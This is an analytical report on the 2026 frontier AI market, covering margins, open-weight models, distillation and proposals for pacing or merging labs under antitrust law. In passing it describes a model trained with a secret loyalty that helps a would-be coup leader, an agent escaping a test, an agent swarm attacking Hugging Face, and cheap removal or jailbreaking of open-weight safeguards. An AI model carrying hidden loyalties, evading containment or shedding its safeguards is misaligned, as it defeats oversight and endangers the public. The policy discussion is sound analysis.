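Even a monopolist can lose money for years while it builds data centers or develops its next product. Showing that competition caused a loss therefore requires evidence that customers had alternatives good enough to force the price down.

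#### High margins without a monopoly

An 85 percent gross margin shows that Anthropic's prices are well above its average cost of serving customers, so competition in late 2026 was not as close to the Bertrand model as Korinek and Vipra had found it two years earlier. The margin does not prove that Anthropic has a monopoly, because a company that spends 60 percent of its revenue on research needs a gross margin of at least 60 percent to break even, however many rivals it has.

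An 85 percent margin corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.2 under the markup formula, close to what Demirer and colleagues found. But the formula uses the cost of supplying one more unit, and Anthropic's next customer may need expensive chips rented at short notice. In that case, the margin on that customer would be lower than the average.

A shortage of chips can also keep prices high in a competitive market. Suppose twenty companies sell identical models but have only enough chips to serve half of the people who would buy at cost. The price will rise until half of those buyers give up, even if no company can influence it. The resulting profits would disappear once there were enough chips, while a monopolist's could last.

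Anthropic's commitments may test this. It has agreed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and expects to incur about half of that before 2031. Once Anthropic has to pay for capacity whether or not it is used, selling it at any price above the running cost earns more than leaving it idle. If several developers end up with spare capacity, a price war is likely. Margins that stayed near 85 percent even then would be much better evidence of market power than the same margins during a shortage.

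### How often the lead changes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each led the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by users' preferences, at some point in 2024. Anthropic led briefly in March, Google displaced OpenAI in early August, and OpenAI was back in first place by November.

The gaps were small in November 2024, when OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 points, Google's 1,303 and Anthropic's 1,286. A 37-point lead means users would prefer OpenAI's answer to Google's about 55 percent of the time. The original GPT-4 scored 1,186, so OpenAI had gained 154 points in about 18 months. At that pace, Google was roughly four months behind OpenAI and Anthropic roughly six. This conversion is crude because progress comes in jumps and users can't judge the hardest work from a single answer.

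Sales can shift fairly quickly when a different developer takes the lead. Menlo dates Anthropic's rise among businesses to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Sacra describes companies in 2026 that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task.

Anthropic may have suffered from this in 2026. Its revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter but only 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models had become worse relative to its rivals', and calls OpenAI's Astra impressive. He also points to complaints about how long Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data and to a possible summer slowdown, so the drop in growth can't measure how far ahead OpenAI was.

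Frequent changes in which developer leads make a lasting commercial monopoly less likely, but they may encourage racing, because a developer four months behind has a real chance of catching up and the leader knows this.

### The models that customers can't buy

A ranking of released models depends partly on when companies choose to release them. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI repeatedly put out an update shortly after losing first place. It may have had improvements ready and waited to release them. If so, some of the apparent changes in the lead reflected only who had released a model most recently.

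For the fifteen weeks between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5, most of Anthropic's customers were paying for weaker models than its staff were using. Its market share therefore reflected how the models it sold compared with rivals' products, and a rival could have had an equally strong model in-house.

A fifteen-week release delay would matter more if research sped up. Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. 吕 (2026) explains in *Anthropic更新招股书*, written for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, that this means AI making a year's progress equal to two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic had not found that any existing model met the definition. At that speed, a public model released after a fifteen-week delay would be thirty weeks behind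 the company's best, measured at the older pace.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company with that plan has uses for its best model that bring in no revenue at first. Anthropic's accounts show that it spent roughly $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at most $2.4 billion went to serving customers. At least $6.5 billion went to other uses, such as training and experiments. That gives a rough idea of how much work customers never see, but two companies could spend that much and end up with very different models.

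## Open-weight models and the commoditization of AI

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Customers who can't buy a developer's best model, or don't want to pay for it, can often use an open-weight model that is a few months behind. If open-weight models stay close enough to the best ones, they could lead to commoditization, in which rival products become so alike that they compete mainly on price. The profit from winning an AI race would then be small, but many more people would have powerful AI.

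### What a download includes

The weights are the finished product of training. A company that has them can run the model on its own computers without sending data to anyone, train it further for a particular job, or sell access to it. The developer can't later change the company's copy or take it back.

An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data, the practice problems and the lessons of failed experiments. A rival can copy the current model exactly, but it can't build the next one without doing its own research. It also needs chips to run the copy. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per parameter, just holding it in memory takes 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and serving millions of customers takes far more. Smaller models need fewer chips, and those that fit on a consumer graphics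 card have matched the best AI with a lag of a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Any cloud company can host an open-weight model, so hosts of the same model sell identical products and, as in Bertrand competition, have to price them close to the cost of running them. That leaves little to pay for training. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer. Developers who release their weights must therefore expect to gain later, perhaps because programmers who build on a free model will go on to pay for a better one.

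### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model on a given day and finding the last date on which the best closed model was no better. Epoch AI did this for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average lag of four months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores could plausibly be due to chance. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

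Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5, from the previous August, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 18, so by scores alone it was five months behind. It was also 6 points below the best closed model on sale. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to nearly 8 points but lengthened the lag by only three days. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had recently advanced by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points is about seven months of progress.

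The lag also depends on the test. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and several evaluators looked for the closed model it most resembled. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index of hard benchmarks. CAISI, a US government testing center, ran its own evaluations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short cybersecurity tasks and longer simulated attacks on computer networks.

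| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. These lags are all measured from the date a company releases a model. An argument about takeover must also include the time before release when only the company's own staff can use the model, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

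Researchers disagree about whether the lag of open-weight models is shrinking. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months from 2023 to late 2025 and a slightly longer one in 2026. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles. One lab makes a leap, such as reasoning models or autonomous agents, and the others work out how it was done. By their count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first good agent. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle.

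That trend is based on three cycles and depends on which model is chosen as the starting point. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out at about the same time as Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been releasing a model every 51 days on average, so roughly three newer models would have come out while open-weight developers were catching up with Opus 4.5.

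### Why people still pay for closed models

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 percent of the market. Open-weight models performed about 90 percent as well as closed ones on release and cost 87 percent less to use, according to MIT Sloan's summary, yet closed models processed nearly 80 percent of the tokens. Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* gives Nagle and Yue's estimate that customers could save over 70 percent of their spending, or about $25 billion a year worldwide, by switching wherever an open-weight model was the better deal. They suggested that switching costs, loyalty to familiar brands and poor information kept customers from switching.

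Some of those customers may have had good reasons not to switch. Suppose a programmer costs a company $100 an hour and uses $5 worth of a closed model each hour. An open-weight model would save $4.35 of that, but the company would lose money by switching if the weaker answers wasted more than about 2.6 minutes of the programmer's time each hour. We can't tell from average benchmark scores how often this happens.

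Usage has since moved toward open-weight models. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that they processed 69 percent of the tokens in a more recent snapshot of OpenRouter. Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI had sold to developers in March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. But if open-weight models still cost 87 percent less, their 69 percent of tokens would account for only about 22 percent of spending on OpenRouter.

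The price difference between closed and open-weight models now varies widely. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. It paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Tunguz calculated that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2. The largest open-weight models need a lot of hardware, which costs money whatever the license.

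Graylin doubts that AI will produce a windfall for developers. He told DW that Kimi K3 "commoditizes frontier models" because 98 percent of customers wouldn't pay 10 to 20 times more for a slightly better model. He may be right about most customers, but the other 2 percent could include the biggest spenders. Anthropic kept a gross margin of about 85 percent in the first half of 2026, when open-weight models were only a few months behind.

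### American companies on Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use them (House Homeland Security Committee 2026). They found that businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. They added that American developers offered no open-weight alternative at a competitive price and quality.

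Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and that its assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor the food delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Alibaba's market share by revenue would be zero at both companies, however much they used its models, so an HHI computed from sales would not count this use.

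Independent models are also hard to count because companies can modify a model and rename it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted over 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face. Someone worried about correlated failure shouldn't treat these as independent systems.

The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they wanted the government to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open-weight models. Their worry about dependence is plausible, but it applies mainly to future models, since a company like Airbnb can keep running the Qwen model it has already downloaded even if Alibaba never releases another.

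Future models may not be free. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and according to the chairmen, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The chairmen also say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support. Commoditization that depends on this support could end if the state withdraws it.

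### Distillation

Distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs, is one way for followers to catch up. A Reuters investigation, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did it:

1. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1.
2. They translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages.
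3. They used the examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen further.

A developer pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* explains that reusing answers works less well for agents. An answer used to contain most of what a rival needed, but agents learn from elaborate practice environments, which the leading companies can keep private.

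#### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In April 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign developers were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of copying one of Anthropic's models this way but continued to support open-weight models in general. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

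Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the training of competing models on their models' outputs. Chinese officials told American officials in July that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as an extension of older American complaints about stolen technology and predicts that it will lead to sanctions on models and algorithms. Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open-weight models.

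Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Figures on computing power suggest that followers have a large advantage. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly in GPT-5's case, that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train its model. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib's source suggests, progress during the delay explains a factor of only 1.6. The remaining factor of about seven could come from distillation, better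 engineering, or training that raised benchmark scores more than real ability.

A newer model provides some evidence against distillation as the main cause. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had about five months earlier. Z.ai probably had little chance to copy this skill from Anthropic's models, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and put filters on Fable 5. Z.ai could still have copied it from GPT-5.5, which was generally available and had made a similar jump in April.

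### Catching up or trailing behind

A developer that relied entirely on distillation would always trail the leader. If the leader released each model two months after finishing it, and copying took four months, the follower would stay six months behind the leader's best model. The follower would need discoveries of its own to overtake the leader.

About five weeks after Claude Fable 5's release, Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, though they still preferred Fable for their daily work. But companies behind the frontier have far fewer chips for research. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023 by Epoch AI's measure, and Chinese models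 have trailed by 4 to 14 months.

Followers would have a harder time if the leaders stopped releasing their best models. Suppose an open-weight developer is six months behind at that point. It can keep learning from the last public models for the next six months. After that it has only its own research, which advances at, say, half the leader's speed. After another year, it is 12 months behind the leader's internal model and needs 24 months to reach that level. But published comparisons would show the open-weight model ahead of every closed model on sale, so the lag would appear to have vanished while it was growing.

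For this to happen, all the leading companies would have to withhold their models, since followers can learn from any model that is released. Low prices might lead the companies to do so, because their chips would then be worth more for internal use than for serving customers. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the claims about distillation are true, closed developers are paying for much of the research that open-weight models depend on.

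### What a six-month lag leaves the leader

AISI measures cybersecurity skill by the length of the tasks a model can reliably do, in terms of how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and three months later it revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Suppose the leader can now do eight-hour jobs of some kind and the best open-weight model is six months behind:

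| Task length doubles every | Leader a year ago | Open-weight model today | Leader today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 1.4 hours | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 month | 7 seconds | 7.5 minutes | 8 hours |

In every row, the open-weight model can do every job the leader could do a year ago, so nobody can charge much for those jobs. It can also do many of the jobs the leader has become able to do since then if the doubling time is eight months, but almost none of them if it is one month. In the one-month case, the open-weight model will manage eight-hour jobs too six months later, but by then the leader will be doing jobs that take 512 hours.

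Rapid commoditization is therefore compatible with a very large lead. A customer who wants last year's work done cheaply has many suppliers, but a government worried about what the leader's AI could do tomorrow may find no comparable system elsewhere. In the second of two essays on the subject, Interconnects predicts a similar commercial outcome, in which a few frontier companies form an oligopoly, while open-weight models create more value overall but spread the revenue across many firms.

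### Does openness make a race safer?

Open-weight models weaken the argument that the winner of a race could charge monopoly prices, and at today's pace they make it harder for one company to dominate. If developers believed that rivals would soon give away a model nearly as good, they would have less to gain by hurrying. In Gan's model, labs would stop racing altogether if they all published their findings immediately.

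Bostrom was less hopeful in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and he favored openness about safety techniques and developers' goals at any time. But he thought that sharing code and scientific results could tighten the competition just as advanced AI was arriving. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that caused a delay or limited performance. For example, a developer with a two-month lead would lose it by using a safety method that takes three months.

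Gan's result holds only if developers share their findings completely and immediately. If findings spread after a few months, one developer can still gain a small lead, and a rival is always close enough to take it.

Today's open-weight releases fit neither case well, because most of them come from followers. Publishing a model reveals nothing about Anthropic's methods and doesn't bring a follower such as Z.ai any closer to Anthropic. But a developer a year behind can download the model and build on it, which increases the number of companies within a few months of the leader. Whether that adds danger depends on factors on which models of AI races differ, such as how much developers fear a rival's victory.

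#### Releases that nobody can recall

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. AISI points out that an open-weight developer loses all these options permanently, because people can copy the weights and run them in private. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps little, since anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. The House chairmen say that removing safeguards costs a few thousand dollars.

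GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards to begin with. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Their employer competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. Researchers at Epoch AI used it to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

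The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models across a range of cybersecurity tests. Banks and software companies with access to the best closed models could use that time to find and fix flaws. Defenders can also use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defenses developed against one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital can't change tactics as quickly as criminals, who do so in a week.

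For the most dangerous capabilities, the risks of wide access could outweigh all the benefits of competition. If each group able to misuse a model has an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the total risk is 0.5 percent with five such groups and 63 percent with a thousand. This calculation assumes that one group acting alone can cause a catastrophe, which is more plausible for engineered viruses than for attempts to take power, because a group trying to take power with a downloaded model would face governments and companies with stronger AI.

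Open weights also make shared limits harder to enforce. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly don't cover open-weight ones. A government could order every company to stop selling a dangerous model, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. It could still limit the training of larger models by monitoring chips, but each new open-weight release would let a secret project start from a more capable model and use fewer chips.

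## One project, several projects or an agreed pace

A government that feared an AI race could merge the leading developers into one project, or keep them separate and limit how fast they go. Both plans depend on the frontier already being concentrated, because it is far easier to merge or restrain five companies than fifty. They also depend on nobody outside the group being able to take the lead soon, which is doubtful when open-weight models are only a few months behind.

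### One Western project

Davidson and Hadshar, two researchers at Forethought, weighed the first plan in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024).

A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to cut corners. Davidson and Hadshar expected this benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and governments could regulate separate companies instead of merging them. Competing companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products.

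The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. In most racing models, removing the last rival brings the biggest benefit, and a Western merger would leave at least one rival. But the merger could lengthen the American lead, and a project with a long lead can slow down later without losing it. If five equal labs pooled everything, they would have five times as many chips as any of them has now. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a fivefold increase is equivalent to about 19 months of progress in methods. The real gain would be smaller, since the project would still need chips for its customers.

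China might respond by merging its own developers. If it also gained a factor of five, the gap would stay the same and both sides would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Davidson and Hadshar added that one big project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and that China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. It might also be politically hard to pause a project founded to beat China, however long its lead. Their best guess was that racing between the two countries would intensify.

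A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, and spies might attack earlier, before its defenses were ready. A merger might therefore do more to keep models away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the most resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal them. The government could instead protect several companies, or require them to meet a high security standard themselves.

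The clearest effect would be to concentrate power. The project would control all Western frontier AI and would not have to sell it to keep up with anyone. It would also be closer to the government, since the president's attention would no longer be divided among several companies. Davidson and Hadshar considered safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and resell the project's models, or banning it from lobbying and buying media companies. They doubted that these would be as robust as competition. A company with rivals has to keep selling to survive, but a project that had become very powerful could drop the safeguards.

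They concluded that it was very unclear whether merging would be good, and guessed that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. The answer depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which they put below 10 percent. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a quarter. If the risk is 8 percent, the merger lowers it by 2 percentage points, so merging is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship (counting the two outcomes as equally bad). If the risk is 40 percent, the merger lowers it by 10 points. Two people who agree about how a merger would affect competition could therefore still disagree about whether to merge, because they estimate the risk of takeover differently.

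### How a few people could use AI to seize power

Davidson and Hadshar returned to the danger of dictatorship with Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the country running, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do these jobs would remove this obstacle.

The three researchers described several ways this could happen. A leader could replace staff with AIs that obey only him. Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it had a chance to help him. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI that was very good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

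Having fewer projects makes all of this easier. A secret loyalty is hard to find without experts and models as good as the developer's own. If four rival labs each had an independent 30 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one lab would succeed would be 76 percent. After a merger, no Western lab outside the project would have the skills to look. Exclusive access to the best models would also last longer, because competition normally pushes a company to sell them to people who might use them to defend themselves.

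However, more projects mean more leaders who might attempt a coup. Suppose each leader has a 2 percent chance of trying. The chance of at least one attempt is then 2 percent with one project and 9.6 percent with five. If half of the single project's attempts would succeed, the risk of a successful coup is 1 percent. Five projects are safer only if more than about nine in ten of their attempts would fail.

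They might well fail that often if the projects were equally capable, and leaders who expected to fail would be less likely to try. But four rivals far behind the leading project might do little to stop it. Five equally capable companies also wouldn't give much protection against a head of government who could pressure all of them at once. The argument for several projects therefore requires rivals that are close in capability and politically independent of each other, which can't be determined by counting companies.

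### The petition and Amodei's plan

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces the text, which had 1,224 signatures at the time. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI that automates AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

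OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. In an early count, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed it, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's, while xAI was notably absent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma. But if each lab would slow down once the others did, they are in a stag hunt, and reliable monitoring might be enough to end the race.

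In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more detailed plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents that was more capable and no better behaved could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

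His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

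Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. This step also makes the second more feasible, because labs would find out sooner if one of them sped up.

The second step assumes that the frontier consists of a few companies in democratic countries and that everyone else is far enough behind. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without giving up America's lead. But Chinese models have often been only months behind American ones. If American companies gained an extra year by going at half speed for two years, a Chinese developer that started six months behind and continued at full speed would catch up after one year.

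In that example, the follower is assumed to make all its progress by itself. If it depends heavily on distillation, it will slow down when the leaders do, because there will be less to copy. How long American companies could hold back without losing their lead therefore depends partly on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, which is still disputed. Limits on China's access to chips, which Amodei supports, would give American companies more time.

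In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for a law. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he wanted a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without people in the loop, and a broader rule for pacing the frontier. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

### What the companies signed at the White House

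On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Four chief executives signed for their companies: Pichai (Google), Amodei (Anthropic), Zuckerberg (Meta) and Huang (Nvidia). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to have four layers of controls:

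1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

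The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

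The accord does not limit how fast companies may train or release more capable models. Its opening principle makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. That suits dangers a company can control internally, such as an agent escaping from a test, but it does nothing about the danger one company creates for everyone else when its speed makes rivals hurry.

The third layer could still help with pacing later, if the auditors told the other companies or the government how far each lab had progressed. The accord requires the auditors to check safety controls and report to the company's own board, so a rival would learn nothing from them.

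### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

In the earlier pricing example, three rivals sold 60 units in total at a price of 40, and each earned 400. If they agreed to sell 40 units, the price would rise to 60 and each would earn about 533. Their customers' surplus would fall from 1,800 to 800. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements like this.

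An agreement to slow research could be just as profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 60 cents of every dollar of revenue on research and lost about 4 cents. If every lab had halved its research at the same time and none had lost customers, Anthropic would have made a profit of about 26 cents per dollar. The labs would benefit whether or not AI was dangerous, so wanting an agreement is weak evidence of their motives.

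American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, and that a court could see a joint pause as such an agreement.

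Safety might not be an acceptable defense even under the rule of reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. A company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

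The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides by itself whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs its own contract with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still stops another's work |
| The labs promise each other to pause | High; a court could find it illegal *per se* |
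| A law requires them to pause | Mostly gone, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

Commitments, monitoring and penalties would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. The first arrangement carries almost no legal risk but would accomplish the least.

#### Joint standards

Agreements on safety tests and standards are easier to defend. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law that requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm. The law does not cover agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress make a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable restrictions tied to a specific danger.

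Companies have had little official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a request from Anthropic for new guidance, and the two agencies have since opened an inquiry into the subject. The Mercatus Center also recommends applying the rule of reason to safety testing and standards, with safe harbors where appropriate.

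In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined 14 ways for AI companies to cooperate, from sharing profits to helping a rival instead of racing it. They focused on European competition law and found possible conflicts, but thought companies could reduce them by designing the cooperation carefully.

Courts have good reasons to look closely even at cooperation on safety. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research program to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In another case, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic pipes out of a safety code, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to them.

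Felstead wrote both articles before the White House accord, but the accord falls on the safer side of the distinctions he drew. The four layers operate inside each company, and the planned meetings are about standards. If the executives began discussing training schedules or release dates, the meetings would look much more like those of a cartel. The president's signature would not necessarily protect them, since the Supreme Court held in a 1940 case about oil companies that officials' tacit approval of an agreement did not make it legal.

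#### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies that make them on September 18, 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. They say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. The companies could answer that the four executives expressed similar opinions in public without agreeing to do anything.

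The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would reduce competition. Asking the government to limit the pace of AI development, as the petition's signatories might eventually do, is therefore much safer legally than agreeing on a limit privately.

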